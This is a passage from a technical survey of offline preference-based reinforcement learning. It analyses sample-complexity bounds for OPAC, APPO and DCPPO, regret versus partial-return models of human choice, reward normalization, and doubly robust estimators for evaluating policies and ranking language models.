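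Including the full history in the state always satisfies the condition, but it removes the advantage of step-wise coverage. The state and action at the last step then identify the whole trajectory, so C equals C_tr. Language models are usually described this way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. OPAC's guarantee is therefore most useful where many histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one position by several routes. For language models, a useful bound would need a coefficient such as C_r, which depends only on errors possible within the reward class.

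### What one label per trajectory costs

Suppose H = 100, so that returns lie between 0 and 100, and a loss of 10 is acceptable. Setting H²·√(C/n) equal to 10 gives

n = H⁴·C/10² = 1,000,000·C.

OPAC would thus need about C million labelled trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It would also need about a million rounds, each with an exact joint minimization over rewards and value functions.

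No algorithm can improve on the rate for numerical labels. Ren and Xie prove this using a chain of H steps. Each step has two actions, one slightly better than the other, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. When n is at least 64H², every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least H²/(1024·√n). The upper and lower bounds depend on H and n in the same way but differ greatly in size. At H = 100 and n = 640,000, the lower bound is only 0.012.

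For data that record the reward at each step, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² trajectories for a loss of ε, compared with H⁴/ε² here. In the example, these bounds are 10,000 and one million trajectories. They attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one number.

The H⁴ rate describes very noisy scores, such as a pass or fail that reflects the return only on average. In the construction behind this rate, the label is always 0 or H, so its standard deviation is about H/2. If the noise were instead the sum of independent errors at each step, its standard deviation would be of order √H, and the same argument would give only H³/ε². With exact labels, about H trajectories would be enough to identify the better action at every step of the chain.

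### From scores to preferences

To learn from comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared reward loss with the negative log-likelihood of the choices. Ren and Xie assume that τ beats τ′ with probability σ(ω(R(τ) − R(τ′))), where R is the return and ω sets how sensitive people are to differences. The suboptimality is then at most, up to constants and logarithms,

√(1 + 1/α)·[H²·√(C/n) + √(c_ω·H·C/n)].

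Here α is ω²/2 times the smallest slope of the sigmoid between −ωH and ωH, and c_ω is another constant that depends only on ωH. Ren and Xie describe this as preserving the dependence on H and C up to constants of the preference model, but those constants also depend on H and can be enormous. With ω = 1 and H = 100, 1/α is about 5 × 10⁴³, which raises the requirement from a million to about 5 × 10⁴⁹ comparisons, times C.

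Lower sensitivity helps only up to a point, because choices become nearly random when ω is very small. The best case is ω ≈ 2.4/H, where 1/α is about 4.6H². The bound therefore grows at least as fast as H³·√(C/n) for every ω. In the example, the guarantee requires at least 46 billion × C comparisons.

Part of this increase comes from the algorithm's use of the same weight for the Bellman loss and the preference loss, which makes 1/α multiply the errors from both. With a separate weight for each, the same proof gives

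H²·√(C/n) + √(c_ω·H·C/(α·n)).

At ω = 2.4/H, the second term grows only as H^1.5, so the overall rate is the original H², but at ω = 1 the exponential factor remains. Ren and Xie's lower bound is for numerical labels, so it doesn't show how much of that factor is unavoidable with preferences.

### When every step must succeed

The guarantees for OPAC so far rely on the return being a sum. In some tasks, such as writing a proof, one mistake ruins the result. Ren and Xie model this with an all-success objective, where each step either succeeds or fails and a trajectory is worth 1 only if all H steps succeed.

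Their example is again a chain with two actions at each step, one of which is correct. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, so C = 2. Only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds, and all the others have the label 0 whether they contain one mistake or fifty. Every algorithm has a worst-case expected loss of at least

¼·(1 − n·2^(1−H)).

With H = 30, even 268 million trajectories leave a loss of at least 1/8. Comparisons don't help, because when both trajectories fail, each is equally likely to be preferred. If the data recorded success at each step, one trajectory would be enough to identify every correct action.

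The same random data are much more informative when a trajectory's score is a sum over its steps. A trajectory with 60 correct steps tends to score higher than one with 50, so every label carries some information about every step.

The exponential factor C_tr also depends on how good the data-collecting policy is. If the policy chooses correctly 99% of the time at each of 100 steps, about 37% of its trajectories succeed, and C_tr is only 2.7. At 50% per step, C_tr is 2¹⁰⁰. Labels for complete solutions can therefore work well when the starting model already solves a fair share of the problems.

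Ren and Xie extend OPAC to some outcomes that are not sums of step rewards. The rule that combines the step rewards must be known and must allow values to be calculated step by step. The bound then depends on two more coefficients. The first is large when clearly different step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes, and the second is large when they lead to nearly the same results in the value calculation. In the all-success chain, the first coefficient is at least 2^(H−1). It can also be infinite for an ordinary sum, because moving reward from one step to another can leave every return unchanged. The separate theorem for sums avoids this problem because it requires accurate returns but not accurate step rewards.

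### Running the algorithms

FREEHAND's planning step is computationally hard in general. For every policy, it must find the worst reward in a set defined by a likelihood constraint, and also the worst transition model if the transitions are unknown. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests replacing the constraint with a likelihood penalty and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward.

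Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a likelihood penalty without the right multiplier does not guarantee statistical efficiency. Their algorithm, APPO, uses a different penalty. It first fits a reward r̂ to the comparisons and a transition model to the recorded steps. It then sets up a game in which the policy maximizes its value relative to the data-collecting policy, while an adversary chooses a reward r to minimize the same quantity. The adversary pays a penalty proportional to the average over pairs of trajectories of

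|(r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)) − (r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁))|.

The penalty grows as the differences in return between trajectories, computed with r, move further from those computed with the fitted reward. Computing the penalty requires no human judgements, so APPO can use a large set of unlabelled trajectories alongside a smaller set of comparisons.

In the main version of APPO, the adversary chooses a value function f instead of a reward. Given the policy and the transition model, f determines a reward, which is f(s,a) minus the expected value of f at the next step. The adversary's objective is then OPAC's policy loss plus the penalty, and the policy update is the same as OPAC's. Each round is an ordinary minimization, which developers can approximate with neural networks and gradient descent.

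Kang and Oh prove a bound on the number of samples APPO needs, but the proof assumes that trajectory coverage, the C_tr from FREEHAND's worst case, is bounded. They also tested a neural-network version on continuous control tasks, where it performed about as well as the best existing methods. They say no earlier algorithm for offline preference data had combined a statistical guarantee with a practical implementation.

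## Learning values from single choices between actions

If a person looks ahead when choosing between two actions at a single step, the choice reflects each action's long-run value Q, which depends on the rest of the episode. An algorithm can therefore fit Q to the choices first and recover the reward from Q only if necessary.

### Comparisons driven by the optimal Q

Zhu and colleagues assume that a person in state s prefers action a to action b with probability σ(Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,b)). Q\* is the Q-function of the optimal policy, so the person compares the expected return of each action if every later action were optimal. If Q\* is linear in known features, the maximum likelihood theorem for linear rewards applies with Q\* in place of r. When the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space well, taking the action with the highest fitted Q\* gives a good policy without planning.

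Pessimism is harder to add here than in a bandit. It requires a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy π. That value depends on Q^π, but the comparisons only constrain Q\*. Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, so it does not determine the value of a suboptimal policy. Zhu and colleagues leave the problem open.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* obtains a guarantee under partial coverage without pessimism. Its algorithm fits the optimal advantage A\* = Q\* − V\* at each step by maximum likelihood, then takes the action with the highest fitted advantage. The theorem has two main conditions:

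- Coverage: the data include the states that the best policy visits, and the comparisons there involve every action. A coefficient C_act measures how much larger the error in A\* can be at those states than in the data. Whoever collects the data can choose which actions to compare but often has little control over which states occur.
- Soft margin: among the states that the best policy visits, the share in which a given worse action comes within t of the best one is at most (t/t₀)^β.

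Let R be the largest possible return, N the bracketing number of the class of advantage functions, and κ the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope over the possible advantages. With n comparisons at each step, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

R·H·|A|·(κ²·C_act·log(HN/δ)/(t₀²n))^(β/(β+2)).

The fitted policy picks a worse action only if the error in the fitted gap is at least as large as the true gap. When it does, either the true gap is below a threshold t, which the margin condition makes rare, or the error is at least t, which has probability at most the mean squared error divided by t². Choosing t to balance these two probability bounds gives the exponent. Halving the resulting bound takes eight times as much data at β = 1, four times at β = 2, and twice if the best action is always better by at least a fixed amount (β = ∞).

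The printed theorem differs from this bound in two ways. It omits R, although doubling all rewards and halving people's sensitivity to them would double the loss without changing the rest of the bound. It also contains a factor that falls to zero as β grows, which would imply no loss when β = ∞. The argument above gives a number between 1 and 2 in place of that factor.

The theorem also needs the best action to be unique, because the paper's margin condition permits ties. Suppose two first actions are equally good, but the data cover only the states that follow one of them. An arbitrarily small error can make the fitted policy choose the other action, leading to states where its choices have no basis in the data.

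If the transition probabilities are known, pessimism can replace the margin condition, though neither paper takes this approach. A policy's value minus the best policy's value equals the expected sum of A\* along the first policy's trajectories. For each policy, an algorithm could compute this sum under every Q\* in a confidence set and keep the lowest result, then choose the policy whose lowest result is highest. By the usual argument for pessimism, the loss would be at most the total error in the Q\* gaps along the best policy's path, which shrinks as 1/√n under the same kind of coverage.

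Comparing actions has a large advantage over comparing trajectories because the constant κ depends on how much one action can change the return, not on the total return. If H = 100, each step earns a reward of up to 1 and no single mistake lowers the return by more than 2, κ is about 9.5 for action comparisons. For trajectory comparisons, where the return can reach 100, it is about 10⁴³. The advantage disappears in tasks where one action can ruin the rest of the episode.

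### DCPPO: from observed choices to a reward

Often the data record only what a person did, because nobody asked them to compare options. Economists analyze such data with dynamic discrete choice models. For example, someone who decides every month whether to keep or replace an ageing machine weighs the price of a new one against future breakdowns, along with temporary factors that the analyst can't see. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) use this model, which they trace to Rust (1987) and to Hotz and Miller (1993). They build on it an offline algorithm called Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization (DCPPO).

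At step h, the person picks the action with the highest Q_h(s,a) plus random noise. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing a is

π_b(a|s) = exp(Q_h(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_h(s,a′)).

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of the reward. The values satisfy

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + γE[V_{h+1}(s′)] and V_h(s) = Σ_a π_b(a|s)·Q_h(s,a).

Here γ is the person's discount factor, unrelated to the constant γ in the likelihood bound for linear rewards. A person with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward. Unlike Q\*, this Q assumes that the person will go on making the same noisy choices. Taking the action with the highest Q would therefore improve on the person's behaviour without necessarily being optimal, which is why DCPPO recovers the reward and plans afresh:

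1. For each step, find the Q̂_h that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Convert Q̂_h into choice probabilities and use them to average Q̂_h over actions. The result is V̂_h.
3. Regress Q̂_h(s,a) − γV̂_{h+1}(s′) on the features of (s,a), where s′ is the recorded next state. The regression averages over the randomness in s′, and its prediction is the estimated reward.
4. Plan backwards from the last step. For each action, add the estimated reward to a regression estimate of the next state's value, then subtract a penalty that is larger where the data are thin. Choose the action with the highest result.

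The guarantee applies when rewards and values are linear in d features φ(s,a) and the MDP is linear, meaning that the expected value of the next state is linear in φ(s,a) for every value function. The matrix of features in the data must also be at least a fixed fraction of the matrix that the best policy would produce. This is single-policy coverage, as in the pessimistic results for bandits.

Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the choice probabilities, measured on the states in the data, shrinks as 1/n with no exponential factor. Converting probabilities into Q multiplies the squared error by H²·e^(2H)·|A|². The final suboptimality is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

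(1 + γ)·|A|·d^(3/2)·H²·e^H/√n,

where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They also extend the method to kernel functions, a flexible class that includes nonlinear rewards.

The factor e^H, about 22,000 at H = 10, arises because Q can range from 0 to H, so a person may choose a poor action as rarely as once in e^H choices. With ten steps, two actions, ten features and γ = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rate that Li and colleagues quote for observed rewards, dH²/√n, gives a million trajectories for the same loss.

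Whether the exponential factor is necessary remains open. Choices depend only on differences in Q within a state, so bounding those differences should help here, as it does for action comparisons. If Q differs by at most b between any two actions in the same state, each action is chosen with probability at least e^(−b)/|A|, however long the episode.

### Fixing Q at zero for one action

Adding any amount c_h(s) to the Q of every action in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. To determine Q uniquely, Li and colleagues assume that some action a₀ has Q(s,a₀) = 0 in every state. They say this doesn't affect the rest of their analysis, but it does change the recovered reward.

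If Q_h rises by c_h(s), so does V_h. The third step of the algorithm then returns

r_h(s,a) + c_h(s) − γE[c_{h+1}(s′)].

DCPPO's planner adds up rewards without discounting. Over a complete episode, the extra terms sum to

c₁(s₁) + (1 − γ)·(c₂(s₂) + … + c_H(s_H)).

When γ = 1, only c₁(s₁) remains, so the reward change is of the kind described at the start for comparisons of complete trajectories, and it doesn't affect which policy is best. When γ is below 1, the sum depends on which states the policy visits, so the best policy can change.

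For example, suppose a person with γ = ½ makes choices in two periods. In the first, they choose between studying, which gives no reward, and working, which gives a reward of 0.7. In the second, every action gives a reward of 1 if they studied and 0 if they worked. Let a₀ be studying in the first period and either action in the second.

| | Study | Work |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, first period | 0 | 0.7 |
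| True reward, second period | 1 | 0 |
| True undiscounted return | 1 | 0.7 |
| Q behind the person's choice | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Q after fixing a₀ at zero | 0 | 0.2 |
| Recovered reward, first period | 0 | 0.2 |
| Recovered reward, second period | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered undiscounted return | 0 | 0.2 |

With unlimited data, DCPPO recovers the last three rows and chooses work, losing 0.3. No other algorithm could reliably avoid this mistake, because a person whose true rewards were the recovered ones would make exactly the same choices, and for that person work is better. Every algorithm therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.12 in one of the two cases.

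The theorem holds for the second person, whose Q is zero for a₀. But this assumption is very restrictive as a claim about the world. Li and colleagues take rewards to be between 0 and 1, so a zero Q means that a₀ gives no reward and, if γ is above 0, leads only to states where no further reward can be obtained.

The linear version has the same restriction. It sets φ(s,a₀) to zero, so under the linear-MDP assumption the expected next value after a₀ is zero for every value function. But a function equal to 1 in every state always has an expected value of 1. The assumptions are consistent if a₀ ends the episode and value functions are zero from then on. Other tasks need one more change, even when γ = 1, because DCPPO raises negative values to zero during planning. Normalized rewards can be negative, so this could turn a clear preference into a tie.

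### What econometricians found about normalization

Econometricians encountered this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that choice probabilities alone do not identify the payoff at each step. Applied work commonly sets one action's payoff to zero in every state. This differs from setting its Q to zero, because an action with no immediate payoff can still lead to valuable states. The paper warns that setting the payoff to zero can change predictions about what people would do under new conditions.

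Such predictions are called counterfactuals. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki in which a normalization can even reverse the sign of an estimated policy effect. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues extended the analysis to nearly every counterfactual used in applied studies of single decision-makers. They also showed that when several decision-makers interact, the data may not identify a counterfactual that they would identify for a single decision-maker.

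*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) gives a general necessary condition for choice data to identify the answer to a counterfactual question. All rewards that would produce the same choices must imply the same answer. This condition isn't sufficient, because identification can fail for other reasons.

DCPPO's goal is a counterfactual of this kind whenever γ is below 1, because the goal is to find what would be best for someone who didn't discount. The two people in the example belong to the same group but have different answers. If the planner used the person's own discount factor, the extra terms would cancel and both would get the same answer. The cancellation also requires the transition probabilities to stay the same. Planning in one environment with a reward recovered from choices in another can therefore give the wrong answer, even with γ = 1.

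Outside information about the reward solves this problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that knowing the average reward of one reference policy in every state is enough to select a single reward function, and that this average can be obtained from observed rewards for that policy. In the example, measuring the reward for a₀ in each state would be enough. The true rewards could then be calculated from the choices by working backwards from the second period. This calculation still requires the value of γ, which DCPPO assumes is known.

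### Whether people judge reward or regret

All these methods assume that choices reflect long-run value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this assumption on short trajectory segments. In the usual model, people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. In the paper's alternative, people compare regret, the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over the segment, or minus the sum of the optimal advantages. When each segment is a single action from the same state, V\* cancels and the regret model becomes Zhu and colleagues' model.

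Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because an agent that moves away has taken two steps and must take two more to get back. The partial return and regret models agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

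Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret determine which policies are optimal, even when the choices contain no noise. The best segments have zero regret, so a complete ranking of segments reveals every optimal action. Choices based on partial return can fail to determine the optimal policies. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays 0. A person who chooses by partial return, without noise, prefers winning to the alternative and the alternative to losing. Those choices would be the same if the prize were 9, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking.

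The experiment used a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants learned the payoffs in dollars, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. They scored each model by its average logistic loss on held-out data.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability given to the recorded choice |
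|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the partial return model, but neither predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the researchers counted an answer of "same" as an even split, and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

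The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model when rewards were learned from small training sets, though both models always did so with large ones. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without that part, the model produced policies worse than random driving. All the human data came from one deterministic map whose rewards the participants had just learned, so the study doesn't show how people judge tasks they understand poorly.

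### Reading an advantage as a reward

If people's choices follow regret, an algorithm that assumes they follow partial return learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake does not change the optimal policies, whatever discount factor the planner uses. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can earn more than zero in total, and taking the best action at every step achieves that.

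Estimation error can break this property. When all segments have the same length, adding a constant to the fitted function doesn't change the likelihood, so the data can't determine whether the maximum is zero. Suppose every estimate is too high by 1.5 in the task with a reward of −1 per step. Driving into a wall has a true advantage of −1 but an estimated advantage of 0.5, so a planner that treats the estimates as rewards and doesn't discount will repeat it forever. If the estimates instead add up to a negative number around every loop, the planner will always head for an ending, even in tasks where it should keep going.

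Knox and colleagues checked this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated choices that followed regret. They compared planning with the fitted function as a reward to taking the action with the highest fitted advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better. Both methods were near-optimal in the other two runs.

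The simplest remedy is to use the fitted advantage directly, without planning. Another is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for every step after the end. This moved the maximum fitted advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

The 2023 paper also reinterprets RLHF for chatbots. Developers fit a score to single responses and maximize it one response at a time, as if later turns didn't matter. If labellers judge regret, that score is an advantage, and maximizing it at each turn is the right strategy for the whole conversation. The code is the same under both readings. Which one applies depends on whether labellers consider later turns, and the paper has no data on that.

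### Can instructions change what people compare?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit a chosen model. Showing people each segment's regret or partial return moved their choices towards the quantity shown, but doing this in a real system requires the reward to be known already. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten participants in each group. Rewards learned from the group trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than those from an untrained group. Training on partial return made choices more consistent with that model, but the rewards learned from them were comparatively poor.

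Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models and settings but not others. Choices between actions therefore depend partly on how researchers ask for them, so the choice model a theorem assumes may fit one labelling interface better than another.

In a new game with different rewards, people trained on partial return continued to use it, but the preferences of people trained on regret fit the regret model no better than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out and that group reported more trouble concentrating. Calculating regret requires knowing the best continuation from every state, and the theorems based on Q\* also assume people know this.

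## Estimating how good a given policy is from preference data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how good a fixed policy is from data that a different policy produced. A hospital may want such an estimate for a treatment rule before adopting it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also contain a critic, which estimates the current policy's value so that another component can improve the policy. When the policy was chosen without looking at the estimates, selection can't inflate its estimated value, so pessimism is unnecessary.

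### Fitted Q-evaluation with a learned reward

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove what they describe as the first guarantee for off-policy evaluation from human preferences. For each of the H steps, they assume K recorded transitions (state, action, next state) and n comparisons. In each comparison, a person chooses one of three options: two state–action pairs and a third option that is the same every time. The probability of each choice is proportional to e^r.

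The third option has a reward of zero by assumption. If its true reward is something else, every policy's estimated value shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between policies remain correct. Ordinary preference datasets have no such option and determine the rewards in each state only up to a constant, which can differ between states. The error in a policy's value then depends on which states the policy visits.

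The algorithm works backwards from the last step, starting with Q̂ = 0 after the end of the episode. At each step h, it does the following:

1. Fit a neural-network reward r̂_h to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and subtract the score of the third option.
2. For every recorded transition (s, a, s′), compute the target r̂_h(s,a) + Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)·Q̂_{h+1}(s′,a′).
3. Fit a second network, Q̂_h, to these targets by least squares.

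The estimated value of π is the average of Q̂₁ over the starting states and the actions π takes there.

For example, suppose an action has a fitted reward of 0.1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first state, π takes an action worth 0.8 three quarters of the time and one worth 0.2 otherwise, so the state is worth 0.65. If the second state is worth 0.25, the targets are 0.75 and 0.35, and the regression estimate is close to their average of 0.55. The actions in the next state come from π, not from the records, so another policy can supply the data.

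Like OPAC, the method needs a form of Bellman completeness, but only for the policy being evaluated. If f is any function the second network can represent, the expected value of f at the next step under π must be a smooth function of the current state and action. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that without such an assumption, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with H.

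### What the error bound contains

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected error in the value of π is at most

H·C₁·(K^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(D/K)) + H·(C₁ + C₂)·n^(−β_r/(2β_r+2d_r)).

The first part comes from learning the dynamics and the second from learning the reward.

- D is the number of coordinates that describe a state–action pair, and d is the dimension of the surface on which the pairs lie. An image has many pixels, but the images a robot's camera records may vary in only a few ways. D enters only through √(D/K).
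- β is the smoothness of the expected next-step values.
- d_r is the number of underlying features that determine the reward, and β_r is the smoothness of the reward and of those features.
- C₁ and C₂ measure distribution shift for the transitions and the comparisons. At each step, take the largest ratio between a function's average under π and its root mean square in the data, over the functions that the theorem considers. Adding these ratios over the H steps gives the coefficient.

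If the data have the same distribution as the pairs π visits, C₁ and C₂ both equal H. Because only smooth functions and network outputs count, the coefficients can be much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities. (The printed theorem has d in place of d_r in the last exponent, but the proof and the discussion use d_r.)

The bound is far too loose to use as an error bar. With H = 10, β = 2, d = 10 and a million transitions per step from π itself, the K^(−1/7) term alone is about 14, although no policy can have a value above 10. Reducing that term to 1 would take 10¹⁴ transitions per step. Li and colleagues report no experiments.

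### Does the reward error dominate?

Li and colleagues conclude that reward learning does not limit the accuracy of the final estimate, so that evaluation from preferences is as efficient as evaluation from observed rewards. The theorem supports this only if the reward is simpler than the dynamics. With equal numbers of comparisons and transitions, the reward term shrinks at least as fast as the other one when

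d_r/β_r ≤ d/(2β).

With a million transitions per step, β = β_r = 2 and d = 10, the two rates match at the following numbers of comparisons:

| Features that determine the reward (d_r) | Comparisons needed per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1 million |
| 10 | 19 billion |

Li and colleagues justify the assumption of a simple reward by citing practical systems that learned preferences from small datasets with small networks. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured d_r or β_r in those systems. The table may also be too pessimistic, because this bound has 2d_r in the exponent where ordinary regression has d_r. The extra factor of 2 arises because the proof adds the network's unsquared approximation error to the squared reward error, and a sharper argument should remove it.

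The proof also has a gap in how it handles distribution shift. The targets in step 2 contain r̂ at the recorded transitions, so its errors there affect the regression. But the reward theorem bounds the error only on the distribution from which the compared pairs came. The proof applies this bound to the transition data too, which is valid if the two distributions match. If they don't, the mismatch between comparisons and transitions can multiply the mismatch between transitions and π, whereas Li and colleagues state that the two only add. A small change to the algorithm would avoid the problem by fitting the second network to the next-state values alone and adding r̂ afterwards, so that reward errors never pass through the regression. Completeness would then have to hold for sums of the two networks.

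Finally, the choice model assumes that people judge the immediate reward of a state–action pair. If they look ahead, as in the experiments on regret, r̂ already includes some future reward, and the backward recursion counts it again.

### The probability of beating a reference policy

Another approach avoids reward functions altogether. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate a policy's total preference, which is the probability that people prefer its response to one from a reference policy:

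p(π) = the average of g(s,c,a) over prompts s, responses c from π and responses a from π_ref.

Here g(s,c,a) is the probability that people prefer c to a on prompt s. It need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reference policy has a total preference of ½.

Total preference and expected reward can rank policies differently, even when Bradley–Terry holds. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0. A policy whose responses all have reward 1 wins against it 73% of the time. A policy whose responses have reward 5 with probability 40% and reward 0 otherwise has twice the expected reward but wins only 70% of the time, because increasing a response's reward hardly changes its win probability once that probability is close to 1. Both targets have the same best policy if the policy class includes one that always picks the highest-reward response.

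The data consist of comparisons between two responses a and b, both drawn independently from π_ref, with Z = 1 if a wins and Z = 0 if b wins. There are two simple ways to estimate p(π):

- The direct method fits a preference model ĝ, samples responses from π and averages the predicted probability that they beat the recorded ones.
- Importance sampling reweights the recorded outcomes by w(a) = π(a|s)/π̂_ref(a|s), where π̂_ref is an estimate of the reference policy. It averages ½[w(a)·Z + w(b)·(1 − Z)].

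The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct it. For each comparison it computes

½[G(a) + G(b)] + ½[w(a) − w(b)]·[Z − ĝ(s,a,b)],

where G(a) is the average of ĝ(s,c,a) over responses c from π. The estimate is the average of this expression over the data.

### Why one correct model is enough

If ĝ is correct, Z − ĝ has mean zero for every pair of responses. The second term then has mean zero whatever the weights are, and the first term is correct. If π̂_ref is correct, the weights turn an average over recorded responses into an average over responses from π, so the second term cancels the error in the first on average.

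Take one prompt with a good response and a poor one. The reference policy gives each half the time, π always gives the good one, and people prefer the good one to the poor one 80% of the time. The true total preference is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65. Let the wrong preference model predict 60% instead of 80%, and let the wrong reference model give the good response a probability of 80% instead of 50%. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

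| Estimator | Both models right | Only the preference model wrong | Only the reference model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Importance sampling | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

When ĝ is wrong, the cancellation also requires the predicted chances that c beats a and that a beats c to add up to 1 on average. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the average difference between their sum and 1. Bradley–Terry models always satisfy this condition, but a judge that favours whichever response it sees first does not. If its two predictions are both 0.6, the estimate is too high by 0.1. Averaging ĝ(s,c,a) with 1 − ĝ(s,a,c) restores the condition. Setting ĝ to zero also violates it and makes the estimate too low by ½, although Xu and colleagues say this choice reproduces importance sampling.

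Their main theorem gives the mean squared error as the lowest that any regular estimator can achieve asymptotically, which is of order 1/n, plus terms that vanish faster and a term of order

(error of π̂_ref)² × (error of ĝ)².

If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), this product is negligible compared with 1/n, and the estimator is as precise as if both models were known exactly. Flexible models can therefore converge slowly without making the estimator less precise, provided that the analyst fits them on data separate from the comparisons they correct.

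The theorem also assumes that the ratio π/π_ref is bounded, and larger ratios require more comparisons. When people's choices are close to even, the best achievable variance is about (C^π − 1)/(8n), where C^π is the average probability ratio that Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage. At C^π = 128, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 160,000 comparisons. No dataset would be large enough for the summarization policy with C^π above 10⁴⁹. Only the direct method is usable for such a policy, and it depends entirely on ĝ.

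### Tests of the doubly robust estimator

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences so that the truth was known. They evaluated a language model trained with DPO, whose total preference over the reference model was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference model. Over 500 simulations, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both models were wrong. It fell substantially when either model was right, and was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were right. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average ½, so the wrong preference model satisfied the condition on reversed pairs, and the simulations did not test what happens when that condition fails.

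They also built a training method, DRPO, which maximizes the estimated total preference minus a KL penalty. Its guarantee requires bounded ratios for every policy in the class, which amounts to all-policy coverage. In practice, the method clips large ratios. On summaries of online posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. The 98.5% was against IPO, which has the same target with unlimited data, so the choice of target can't explain that gap. On dialogue data from Anthropic, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and performed about as well as DPO. These results don't show how accurately the estimator measured the quality of the trained policies.

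### Ranking several models

Public leaderboards evaluate many language models at once, usually by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to people's votes. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, instead define each model's score as a function of the choice probabilities, so the score has a meaning whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. They consider three main scores:

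- The Borda score is a model's average probability of beating the others.
- The Bradley–Terry projection is the set of scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds.
- Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps switching between models, favouring the preferred one, and measures the share of time spent on each.

Let μ_jk(s) be the probability that people prefer model j's answer to model k's on prompt s, and F the function that turns these probabilities into scores. A plug-in estimate averages F(μ̂(s)) over prompts, where μ̂ comes from any machine learning method. Frauen and colleagues add to each prompt's F(μ̂) the correction

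Σ (J_jk/e_jk)·(Y_jk − μ̂_jk),

where the sum runs over the pairs of models that people judged on that prompt. Y_jk is the recorded outcome, e_jk is the probability that the pair received a judgement, and J_jk is the derivative of F with respect to μ_jk. As in the estimator for total preference, recorded outcomes correct the predictions, with more weight on pairs that people rarely judged.

In simulations with known scores, they counted how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the truth:

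| Score | Plug-in, n = 1,000 | Corrected, n = 1,000 | Plug-in, n = 3,000 | Corrected, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 17% | 94% | 15% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 9% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 12% | 91% | 5% | 95% |

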